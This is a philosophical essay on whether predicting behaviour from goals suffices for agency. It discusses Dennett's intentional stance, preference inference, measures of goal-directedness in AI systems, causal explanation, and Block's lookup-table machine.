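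The result also depends on the observer's starting odds. After seeing the triangle go straight to its balloon, an observer who had thought agents and devices equally likely would put the odds that it is an agent at 940 to 1, while one who had thought that only one system in a hundred was an agent would put them at about 9.5 to 1.

The grid experiments also leave out much of what Dennett meant by belief. Every agent in them knows where the walls and balloons are, and its mistakes are random. Suppose someone moves the red balloon while the triangle isn't looking, and the triangle goes straight to where it used to be. Dennett would predict this from a false belief. Under the goal mixture, each of those steps would count as an unrelated slip, unless they happened to lead to another balloon. The general theory allows agents that are uncertain about their environment and learn from what they observe,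 but the experiments didn't include any.

### Preferences or irrationality?

Simplicity has to do a lot of work in such a test, because it is what excludes goals that merely repeat the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't do all of this work. They divide the explanation of someone's policy into two parts. A reward function R says how good each action is in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits the policy π if

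p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. For example, you can always say that a man wants the opposite of what he seems to want and is very bad at getting it.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. But consider the mouse that sees a cat on its left and cheese on its right, and goes right. Three very simple explanations fit everything it does:

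- It always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward is 1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- It always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward is −1 for whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- It cares about nothing, and its planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because the policy follows in one short step from the planner p and the reward function R. The three explanations add only a few instructions to the policy, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account, on which the mouse likes cheese, fears cats and sometimes fails to notice them, must also specify which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information makes it more complex. They also point out that reversing both the planner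 and the reward function gives a pair that makes the same predictions and is about equally simple, but attributes the opposite preferences to the mouse.

The measure of simplicity here is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, which depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, and the paper calls this part of its argument semi-formal. A critic who rejects the result on these grounds would still have to justify choosing a language with our judgements about mice built into it. More observation wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works.

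A wrong guess could have serious practical consequences. Suppose a machine tries to serve a person whose preferences it can only infer from behaviour. Whatever the machine does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that people have preferences and wanted to know what they are. But their third explanation attributes no preferences at all, so it describes what *Agents and Devices* would call a device. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a mouse that wants to do exactly what it does from one that wants nothing, or from one that always fails to get what it wants. The grid-world test avoids the last possibility by stipulating how agents plan, distinguishing the best moves from all the others. Armstrong and Mindermann call stipulations like this "normative assumptions".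 They think people must share some of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

This result supports one part of Dennett's account. In his procedure, an observer first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, and only then works out what it believes and wants. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, the observer couldn't reverse these steps and discover from behaviour alone how rational the object is.

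### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Later researchers have mostly tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, which doesn't require deciding whether it is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, on Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that this helps us predict it. Entropy is a measure of randomness.

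The observer first picks out a decision and a utility function, which says how good each outcome is. For every level of success that the system could reach, she works out the most random policy that reaches it. This is meant to express the hypothesis that the system pursues the goal with a certain competence, and nothing more. She then takes whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does. The score is the average advantage of its predictions over pure guessing, in natural logarithms:

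score = average of [log P(action, given the goal) − log(1 / number of possible actions)]

In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse also gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives log 1/2, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

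A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They note that anyone who dislikes this can give avoidance a negative score. Doing so in effect adds an assumption that rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations.

They tried the measure in a small simulated world, where a system has to cross a grid to a goal square while the wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. When they made a good policy more and more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching that goal also fell, because more policies succeed at an easier task and success is therefore weaker evidence of a goal. But when the program searched for a utility function instead of being given one, the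 score stayed high, because the system always went for the nearest goal squares and so still looked strongly directed at those.

The measure avoids one fault of the simple tests by giving a system a score of 0 for any goal it can't affect, so a thermostat doesn't count as directed at the time on a neighbour's clock. But the result depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. If she counts the system's own actions as outcomes, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, which is another form of the theorem about teleo-environments. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals over things other than the actions, such as the state of the room. They mention a penalty on complicated utility functions as an alternative.

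It may also be impossible to tell what a system is ultimately directed at. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for being directed at the second as for being directed at the first. If a thermostat affects people's comfort only through the room's temperature, it must look at least as directed at temperature as at comfort.

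The score also depends on circumstances. In a week when the room never reaches 20 °C, the stuck thermostat gets the same score as the working one for every goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of their environment. They suggest looking at how behaviour changes when someone intervenes, as Kenton and colleagues do. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the system's environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough.

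### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. They offer several variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so walking at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They argue that in such cases we can't distinguish pursuing the goal from moving at random.

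These cases do little to undermine the 2024 measure. If the mouse's choice doesn't affect its utility, every policy achieves the same result, the most random of them is pure guessing, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero in the case without cheese, but reply that no behaviour could score higher there. They are right that the zero doesn't prove the mouse has no goal, since a hungry mouse might search for cheese that isn't there. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence, which is much the same point.

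The objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can separate some of these goals, for instance by replacing the cheese with another food. But each could be divided further, so no finite series of experiments will separate them all, and there may be no fact about which one the mouse wants. As with Stich's frog, the objection casts more doubt on what the animal wants than on whether it wants anything.

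Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. If one sees the other move away, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer modelling both mice must therefore model what each thinks about the other, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This would make the measure hard to use among people or groups of machines, but the answer could still be independent of the observer, just as a chess position can have a best move that nobody can calculate.

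Rajcic and Søgaard claim more broadly that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right, but as with frames of reference, once the observer has specified the model, the fit is a fact about the system. She can't, however, work out the right model from the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many interacting systems, without attributing goals to any of them. They list persistence as one of the features to look for, though an observer still has to decide what a system is persisting in.

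*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) measures how much more likely a policy is to come from drawing a reward function at random and solving for a near-optimal policy than from drawing a policy at random. Xu and Rivera trained a program to estimate this in thousands of small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy contained actions that leave the system where it is, which were rarer in the policies that the program rated as more goal-directed. This clue would count against a lectern, but it might also count against a guard whose goal is to stay at his post.

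*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means it does no better than chance. In a task where the system has to build a tower from blocks of different heights, it loses no marks for a poor choice of blocks if it can't measure them accurately. This separates a lack of effort from a lack of skill, which the 2024 measure doesn't. But the experimenter must find out separately what the system can do, and a score above 1 means she has underestimated its abilities.

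Researchers still have no agreed definition to replace these choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats a precise, measurable definition of goals and beliefs as an open problem. In the meantime, it suggests tracking a system's time horizon, the difficulty of the tasks at which it succeeds about half the time, which doesn't require defining a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a capable system may behave well because doing so serves some other goal, which is a reason to look beyond success.

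### What the observer has to supply

To test whether a thermostat is an agent, an observer needs more than its behaviour. She needs a list of possible goals, a view about how plausible each one is, and a rival description without goals. She must also make assumptions about how a system with a goal would act, what mistakes it would make, and how limited its memory would be. She then has to choose which outcomes to measure and in what range of circumstances.

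She can check some of these assumptions by making predictions. If she attributes a goal to the thermostat in January, when the room is always cold, she can write down what it should do on a warm day in May. She can predict from "keep the room at 20 °C" that the heating will switch off, but she can predict nothing from "do exactly what this thermostat does" until she has seen what it does. If her prediction fails, she may be wrong about the goal or about the thermostat, which might have a stuck contact. This is the part of Dennett's criterion that the theorem does not undermine, because he required a goal to keep producing new predictions as well as fit the behaviour.

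Other assumptions make no difference to any prediction. A mouse that likes cheese and one that hates cheese but always does what it hates will behave identically for ever. So will a driver with no memory and one who never uses his. An observer can still have good reasons to prefer one description, based on knowledge she didn't get from watching the behaviour. She may know, for example, that natural selection would soon eliminate mice that always did what was worst for them.

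An observer cannot distinguish two systems with the same policy, such as a thermostat with a metal strip and one with a chip, by choosing different goals, weights or outcomes.

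## Does predicting a system's behaviour explain it?

Suppose two neighbours own thermostats that follow the same policy. One contains a metal strip that closes a contact as it bends, and the other contains a chip that compares a sensor's reading with a stored number. A guest who has never looked inside either device can predict both by supposing that they want the room at 20 °C. If asked in either house why the heating has just come on, she will say that the thermostat took the room to be too cold. An electrician would give a different answer in each house. Some critics of the predictive criterion think that only the electrician has explained anything, and that the criterion is therefore false.

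### From prediction to missing mechanism

We can set out their objection as an argument:

1. A system is an agent only if its beliefs and goals explain what it does.
2. Beliefs and goals explain what a system does only if they help to produce it.
3. An observer can reliably predict some systems by attributing beliefs and goals that do nothing to produce their behaviour.
4. So an observer can reliably predict some systems in this way although they are not agents.

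The conclusion also assumes that the systems in premise 3 have no other beliefs and goals that do produce their behaviour. Premise 1 is close to Dretske's slogan that the thinking must explain the doing.

One reason to accept premise 3 is that a good basis for prediction may explain nothing. Sailors expect a storm when the barometer falls, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Some thermostats have a lamp that lights up when the heating comes on, and anyone can use it to predict that the radiators will get warm, though the lamp doesn't warm them. The guest's success doesn't show that attributing a goal to the thermostat explains any more than watching the lamp does.

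Another worry is that attributed beliefs may not be causes, even if they explain something in a looser sense. In *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?*, Fodor and Lepore (1993) take the family of views that includes Dennett's to imply that, strictly speaking, nobody has beliefs or desires. They object that what a creature doesn't really have can hardly help it to survive. Jaegwon Kim raised a more general problem. If a complete chain of physical causes leads from the cooling of the strip to the closing of the contact, there seems to be nothing left for a belief to cause.

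Dretske, Fodor, Lepore and Kim wrote about Dennett or the mind in general, years before McGregor's first papers on as-if agency. McGregor and his co-authors never assert the predictive criterion, so the argument's conclusion doesn't contradict them. But they call a goal-based description an explanation, and premise 2 casts doubt on that.

### Kaplan and Craver's standard

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver defended a strict version of premise 2 in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They hold that a neuroscientific model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that it maps onto the mechanism responsible. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, or to those parts' activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

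In one of Kaplan and Craver's examples, you wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel, faster and faster, until they switch to moving in mirror image. A well-known equation uses the speed of the movement to predict the switch. They argue that the equation describes the switch without explaining it, because its variables are features of the moving fingers and don't correspond to anything in the nervous system that moves them.

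A model of the first neighbour's thermostat would meet this standard if its variables were the temperature of the strip, how far the strip bends and whether the contact is closed. McGregor's teleo-environments are much further from meeting it. In the imagined house with the unpredictable visitor, both neighbours' thermostats act optimally, but nothing inside either device corresponds to the visitor or to her chance of arriving.

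The descriptions that McGregor and colleagues call mechanistic might not meet the standard either. They model these descriptions as Moore machines, which have a set of internal states, an output for each state and a rule for moving between states, possibly with some randomness. A thermostat needs only two states, one for heating and one for resting. This two-state machine fits both neighbours' devices, but so does a four-state machine in which two of the states are redundant copies. A theorist who knows only the policy cannot choose between the two machines. Kaplan and Craver would want someone to open the device and find out which states it has.

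However, Kaplan and Craver proposed their standard for neuroscience, where researchers want to know how a brain does something, and other sciences accept explanations that don't meet it. For example, biologists can explain why many animal species produce about as many males as females. When one sex is rare, its members have more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of that sex have more grandchildren, which brings the numbers back into balance. You can accept this explanation without knowing how any species determines the sex of its young. A critic who relies on their standard therefore has to show that explaining an agent's behaviour is more like explaining finger movements than like explaining the balance of the sexes.

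### Why the strategy works

Dennett would agree that the guest hasn't explained how either thermostat works. In *True Believers* he distinguishes having a good strategy from knowing why it works, and illustrates this with astrology. Astrology doesn't work, but suppose we could predict what some people would do from the date and hour of their birth. Dennett would call these people "astrological systems". We could learn the method from astrologers and their books, but we would still wonder why it worked, and the astrologers might not know.

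Dennett gives two different answers to why the intentional stance works. The first is that it works on a thermostat because engineers designed the thermostat to be easy to understand and control in that way, and on people because evolution designed them to believe what they ought to believe and want what they ought to want. Dennett thinks this answer is true but "strikingly uninformative". The second, more informative answer describes the machinery. Anyone can find this answer for a thermostat by looking inside, but Dennett wrote in 1981 that nobody yet knew it for people.

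The two neighbours' thermostats have the same design but different machinery. Predicting them from a goal doesn't reveal which machinery is there, and Dennett warns against assuming that it must do so in people. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists expected to find a "language of thought", in which each belief we attribute matches a brain state built from parts, as a sentence is built from words. Dennett thought some loose version of this would prove correct, because a small increase in what a system has to do tends to make its design vastly more complicated, and language was the only known way to represent an almost unlimited range of things with limited means. But he treated this as a separate empirical claim. People's behaviour shows a real pattern, and scientists have to find out whether a matching pattern in the brain produces it.

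The astrology example can also be used against Dennett. If astrology worked on some people, we wouldn't conclude that Mars made them quarrelsome until we knew why it worked, so a critic can ask why we should conclude that someone has beliefs because the intentional stance works on her. Dennett's best reply is probably that astrologers claim the planets influence people, which could be false even if every prediction came true. On his view, someone who says that a woman believes the shop is open makes no such claim about the mechanism in her brain. But this reply assumes his account of belief, which is what his critics dispute.

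### Two kinds of explanation

McGregor and Chrisley go further than Dennett in defending explanations that leave out the mechanism. They describe two ways of predicting what their imaginary blob will do, from its inner workings or from where it usually ends up, and call them "equally scientifically valid". Only the first requires a scientist to know in detail how the blob moves from one instant to the next.

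Her predictions have gaps as a result. When the blob is heading for the left-hand chute, 5 cm from the line, it could still be slightly to the right of the line at two seconds, because it would have time to cover another 6 cm. She can be sure it is on the left only after two and a half seconds. A scientist who knew the mechanism could usually say where the blob was throughout.

McGregor and Chrisley also point out how clever the blob must be. It must have used the ball's first movements, before the box closed, to choose a chute, although the scientist could see no pattern in the release settings. Describing the blob's goal doesn't explain how it could do this, and if anything makes it more puzzling. The two authors admit that they haven't explained why such systems exist.

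Their argument does help answer Dennett's question about why the stance works. They specify physical conditions in which it would be useful, such as when an outcome is easier to describe than its causes. Both thermostats can meet these conditions, whatever is inside them. From this we learn what the two devices have in common, which we couldn't learn from either wiring diagram. If the first neighbour replaces her metal strip with a chip and notices no difference, the explanation is that both devices keep the room at 20 °C.

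### A division of labour

In *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), Dennett assigned the two kinds of question to two different sciences. He started from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. He wanted to replace it partly with intentional-system theory, an abstract theory of what a rational system with a given history and needs would believe, want and do. He compared this to how mathematicians had replaced the vague idea of a procedure that anyone can follow mechanically with a precise definition. The other science, which he called sub-personal cognitive psychology, would study the inner processes themselves.

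On this division, beliefs belong to the abstract theory. Stich quotes Dennett as saying that beliefs are "abstracta" (constructs used in calculation) rather than "illata" (things a theory posits as existing in their own right). He also describes a case of Dennett's that resembles the two thermostats. Ruth and Sally are robots built to match a person, Mary. Ruth's inner processes closely model Mary's, while Sally's program reaches the same outputs by a different method. Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's, but the beliefs and desires we attribute to Mary predict the actions of all three equally well. According to Stich, someone who attributes them is committed only to the claim that the mechanism, whatever it is, produces behaviour the stance can predict.

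Stich also explains why Dennett wanted to claim so little. We hold people responsible for what they do only if they have beliefs and intentions. If a belief were a particular kind of brain state or program, scientists might discover that people who all say that snow is white have no such state or program in common. We would then have to conclude that they don't share the belief, or even that nobody has beliefs. Dennett's account removes this danger, since no discovery about the brain could show that people aren't predictable from the intentional stance. This is a considerable advantage for a criterion of agency, though it doesn't show that the criterion is true.

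The division suits some purposes better than others. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, was interested in building artificial collaborators and found it unhelpful to treat beliefs as black boxes. Someone building a thermostat would have the same complaint, since "keep the room at 20 °C" specifies what the device should do but not how to build it. By contrast, Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, argues that causation by mental states is visible only when we consider the whole person, and that Dennett was wrong to give up his early view that explanations at this level stand on their own. If she is right, we cannot find a belief's causal role by examining the parts of a mechanism.

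### Can an attributed belief be a cause?

In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) replies to Fodor and Lepore by applying their reasoning to a centre of gravity, to which he had earlier compared a belief. A low centre of gravity helps to keep a sailing boat upright, and the boat will capsize more easily if the crew moves the ballast from the keel to the deck. Yet their reasoning would imply that the boat doesn't really have a centre of gravity, and so that a low one can't have this effect. Dennett's example shows that something can make a difference to what happens without being one of the parts. It shows that being abstract doesn't prevent beliefs from making a difference in this way, but not that they actually do.

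Dennett (1992) had already given a longer answer in *Two Black Boxes*, a story that began as an impromptu response to a talk by Kim. In the story, a wire connects box A, which has two buttons, to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. Button *a* makes the red light flash and button *b* the green one, with about one exception in a billion. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits along the wire, and the same string is almost never sent twice. When scientists alter a string, the amber light almost always comes on. They open the boxes, find an ordinary computer in each and can trace every step from the button to the light. But they can't tell which light a new string will turn on without running it through box B, and they don't know what the strings that turn on the red light have in common.

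The two programmers who built the boxes then explain that each contains a huge store of facts and a program for drawing conclusions from them. Button *a* makes A send B an English sentence that A "believes", and button *b* makes it send one it takes to be false. B checks the sentence against its own store and flashes red if it agrees, green if it disagrees and amber if the string isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can make B flash red by sending it "Whales don't fly" in the right code.

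Dennett concludes that tracing every physical step in every case would leave the regularity unexplained. He also insists that the regularity is causal, since pressing button *a* turns on the red light just as surely as turning the ignition key starts a car. In *Get Real*, he argues that even perfect physicists, like Nozick's Martians, would see the regularity in their own predictions but could not explain it without the intentional stance. This improves on his story about the telephone call, in which the Martian was puzzled only by someone else's success.

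Besides attributing beliefs to the boxes, the programmers reveal that they filled the two stores with much the same facts, which is why A and B agree. An outsider who guessed that red strings are true English sentences could have written new red strings without knowing why A and B agree. So the explanation of the whole regularity combines what the sentences mean with some knowledge of how the boxes came to be that way. A critic could accept this and say that the attributed beliefs explain nothing without the design. Dennett could answer that nobody could usefully describe this design without mentioning beliefs or truth.

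The story also shows how we could test which description is right. Suppose Spain made New York its capital. Box B would still flash green at the sentence "New York is the capital of Spain" until someone updated its stored facts. The light therefore depends on what B "believes", and depends on the truth only to the extent that B's beliefs are accurate. The philosophers in Dennett's story reach a similar conclusion when they notice that some of the stored facts are false.

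### What happens if the goal changes?

The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causal explanation on tests of this kind in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that could affect Y only through X. Explaining Y means showing how Y would have differed if its causes had differed. A barometer's reading doesn't cause a storm, because holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm. McGregor and Chrisley favour this general approach to causation and illustrate it with a sprinkler that people use in hot weather. Turning it on in dull weather wets the pavement but doesn't change the weather.

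The guest can test her description of the two thermostats in the same way. On a day when the room is at 19 °C, she could turn the dial down to 18 °C or hold a candle near the device.

| What happens | In terms of the goal | Metal strip | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room cools to 19 °C and the heating comes on | It takes the room to be too cold | The strip bends and closes the contact | The reading falls below the stored number |
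| She turns the dial to 18 °C and the heating goes off | It wants a cooler room | The dial moves the contact away from the strip | The dial lowers the stored number |
| She holds a candle near it and the heating goes off | It wrongly takes the room to be warm | The strip warms up and opens the contact | The sensor warms up and the reading rises |

If she unscrews the lamp instead, the heating continues as before. By Woodward's test, the lamp does not explain the heating, but the temperature the device "wants" and the temperature it "takes" the room to have both do, because changing either can change the heating. A lectern's supposed desire to stay at the centre of civilisation fails the test, because nobody can change that desire in a way that would make the lectern move.

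Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit reach a similar result without treating the goal as a cause. In *Program Explanation* (1990), they argue that a property can explain an event by ensuring that something will produce it. Suppose a closed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. One molecule strikes the glass hard enough to start the crack, but if it had missed, another would have done it. The heat of the water ensures that some molecule will, and so "programs" for the crack without producing it. The thermostat's setting likewise ensures that something will turn the heating on in a cold room, whether that is the strip in one house or the chip in the other.

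If Woodward is right, premise 3 doesn't apply to thermostats, because their goals help cause their behaviour. Jackson and Pettit accept that the strip or the chip, not the goal, produces the behaviour, but they reject premise 2.

Neither answer covers everything an observer might attribute. The guest could change the thermostat's goal only because the device has a dial, and no dial controls the imagined visitor. If we make her half as likely to arrive each minute, the same policy is still optimal, so her chance of arriving explains nothing about the heating. If we suppose that she wants the heating on all the time, a different policy becomes optimal, but only in the imagined house. The real thermostat will behave differently only if someone alters it. A permissible attribution in McGregor's sense may therefore include both things that make a difference to the system and things that don't.

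We can change people's beliefs by telling them things, but it is difficult to change just one. Fodor and Lepore suggested that it would be useful to know that, say, 87% of creatures that believe P, and believe that Q follows from P, also believe Q. Dennett replied that nobody could establish such a figure by counting beliefs one by one. He imagines a 999-page questionnaire on which 13% of such answers are inconsistent. The best evidence that someone misunderstood the statements "P" and "Q follows from P", he says, would be that she persistently rejected Q. If he is right, changing one belief will normally change others too. We can still ask what a woman would do if she learned that the shop was closed, but the answer will depend on a group of beliefs, and we may not be able to say how much each one contributes.

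### How each thermostat breaks

The guest's description works equally well in both houses until something goes wrong. Dirt may get between the strip and its contact, or the strip may slowly lose its shape, so that after ten years the thermostat keeps the room at 22 °C with the dial at 20. The chip may lose battery power, or return to its factory setting when someone resets it. She couldn't predict any of these faults from the goal alone, or tell which house would have which. Afterwards she could say that the old thermostat now wanted 22 °C. That description would fit its behaviour and give correct predictions for a while, but she couldn't learn from the description that the strip needed replacing.

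Faults like these also show that "the same policy" depends on what we count as an input. The two thermostats respond identically to every sequence of signals from their sensors, but not to dirt or a flat battery. If we counted everything that could happen to them as an input, their policies would differ. Dennett uses the physical stance for such cases.

Explaining less drastic faults may require the design stance. Dennett considers a chess player who keeps falling for attacks in which a knight threatens two pieces at once. He suggests that the player has a bias in choosing which lines of play to stop considering. The player's desire to win explains most of his moves, but not why he makes this mistake and avoids others.

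In *Get Real* Dennett discusses how much such differences matter. He imagines Tweedledum and Tweedledee, who laugh at the same jokes but whose nerve cells use potassium slightly differently, and he thinks this makes no psychological difference. Then he supposes that one recognises faces from a checklist of features and the other from the face as a whole. In unusual conditions, one will probably recognise a face that the other can't, so they will sometimes have different beliefs. If no experiment could ever tell the two apart, he would call the difference physiological. By this standard the neighbours' thermostats have the same goal but differ in how they achieve it and when they fail.

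### A criterion or a complete theory?

A criterion of agency is meant to identify agents, and it can do so without explaining how they work. Dennett compares defining a magnet as a thing that attracts iron with defining it as a thing whose atoms are aligned in a certain way. People could identify magnets by what they did long before physicists discovered the alignment. The discovery explained why magnets attract iron, but it didn't show that people had been wrong to call them magnets. Similarly, the intentional stance doesn't describe the mechanisms inside a system. This omission would be a serious fault in a complete theory of agency, but it isn't one in a criterion unless having a particular kind of mechanism is part of being an agent.

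The comparison with magnets is limited because attraction and alignment go together so reliably that physicists never have to choose between the two definitions. Dennett says that if they found one without the other, what to call it would be the least of their worries. But he stresses that with agents, the same behaviour can come from many different mechanisms. Someone deciding whether to hold a system responsible for what it does may care a great deal about whether to call it an agent.

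The argument from missing mechanism doesn't refute the predictive criterion as it stands, because its defenders can reject premise 2 or deny that premise 3 is true of the systems they count as agents. Either reply requires more than correct predictions, since we can also get those from the lamp on the thermostat. The attributed goal must also let us predict what the system would do if its goal or information were different. Dennett's demand for a large number of new predictions largely meets this requirement, because an observer can hardly make so many without predicting how the system will respond when its circumstances change.

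A defender of the causal theory of action may still insist that beliefs and goals must produce behaviour in the right way. The two thermostats don't support her view, since hardly anyone would say that one is an agent and the other isn't. She needs two systems whose different mechanisms seem to make one an agent and the other not, such as a person and a machine that gives the same replies by finding them in an enormous look-up table.

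## Must an agent have the right kind of inner workings?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation although only one of them is intelligent. His example of the unintelligent system is a machine that looks up every reply in a stored table. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He calls his view psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

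### Aunt Bertha's table

The machine takes part in typed conversations that last an hour. Beforehand, a huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in that time and keeps those in which the second party makes sense. To give the replies a consistent character, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them.

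Block holds that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it in. Yet anyone who could predict Aunt Bertha's replies from her beliefs and desires could predict the machine's replies just as well. For example, if she is vain about her age, the machine will dodge questions about it. The machine is therefore an intentional system by Dennett's definition for the length of the conversation.

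Block's example can be extended beyond typed conversation and beyond an hour. He points out that an intelligent being could have eyes that deliver pictures made of black and white dots, like those in a newspaper. Only a finite number of such pictures can arrive in a finite time, so programmers could in principle list every series of them and store a movement for each. Block answers the objection that a table always runs out by noting that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

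### How big is the table?

Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The programmers can save space by storing a single reply to each thing the judge might say, then a single reply to each thing he might say next, and so on. The number of possible conversations then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, so it is (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰. The smallest volume physicists normally discuss is a cube one Planck length wide, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and the observable universe would hold about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ of these. If each cube stored one conversation, the table would still fill more than 10⁵⁶⁴ universes.

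McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gets a much larger table by letting the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. Even if the judge uses mostly common words, he has about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. McDermott puts the whole table at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries for 50 exchanges, although his own figures imply more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. The table must also store pauses, because the judge would notice if Aunt Bertha divided 40,803 by 203 as fast as she added 347 and 702.

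### What the machine would refute

If the machine is possible and has no thought, then the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for thought. Block needs only this conclusion, and sensible conversation could still be excellent evidence of thought. The conclusion also does not imply that a thinker must work as people do. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but whose psychology differs from ours in many respects, and he says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out only the machine's way of producing the behaviour.

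The case counts against the predictive criterion only if we also assume that a system without thought is not an agent. A defender of the standard theory would readily accept this assumption. Someone who already counts a thermostat as an agent would not, and would have little reason to exclude the machine. McGregor and colleagues can accept the case as it stands, because they study as-if agency and would expect the machine to have as much of it as Aunt Bertha does during the hour.

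Block admits he can't say much about what the machine lacks. He calls it "richness" of processing, and suggests that it may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He compares his argument to rejecting a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive, which we could do without having a better definition. But we are surer that paper clips aren't alive than that a machine that would fill 10⁵⁶⁴ universes isn't intelligent.

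### Dennett's reply

Block reports that Dennett first replied, at a conference in 1978, by amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. This excludes the table, but Block answers that it does so by placing a condition on the processing inside the machine, which is what he had argued for. He adds that some version of his machine may still qualify if a system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, while human beings may not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

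In *Get Real*, Dennett rejects this whole style of argument. Suppose a cow gave birth to something exactly like a shark, atom for atom. A biologist asked whether it was a shark would take the question as a joke. Dennett thinks Block's machine deserves the same response, because a theory of mind only has to hold for what could exist in our world, not for everything we can describe without contradiction. He writes that in our world only "an intelligent, thinking agent" will ever pass such a test.

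Block argues that the machine need only be possible in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim can't depend on how much information fits into a cubic metre. He adds that the machine might not even break the laws of physics, since the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head if matter is infinitely divisible somewhere.

The two men are partly defending different claims. "Every living animal with feathers is a bird" is true, and an imaginary feathered lizard doesn't refute it, but the statement doesn't tell us what a bird is. In his reply, Dennett defends a claim of this sort, that everything in our world that meets the predictive criterion is an agent. In 1981 he made a stronger claim, that being a believer consists in being predictable in the right way. Even one merely possible counterexample would refute that, unless he also denied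 that such a claim must hold in every possible world. In 1994 he did deny this, saying that he doesn't believe in essences of that sort.

Dennett also argues that a table of good answers is the product of intelligent work done in advance. Navigators go to sea with the hard trigonometry already worked out and printed in a book. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing replies to remarks nobody had made yet, the wit would still have been his. So someone who discovers that a brilliant talker is using a table should conclude that an intelligent agent was at work, although she might be unsure "who the intelligent agent was".

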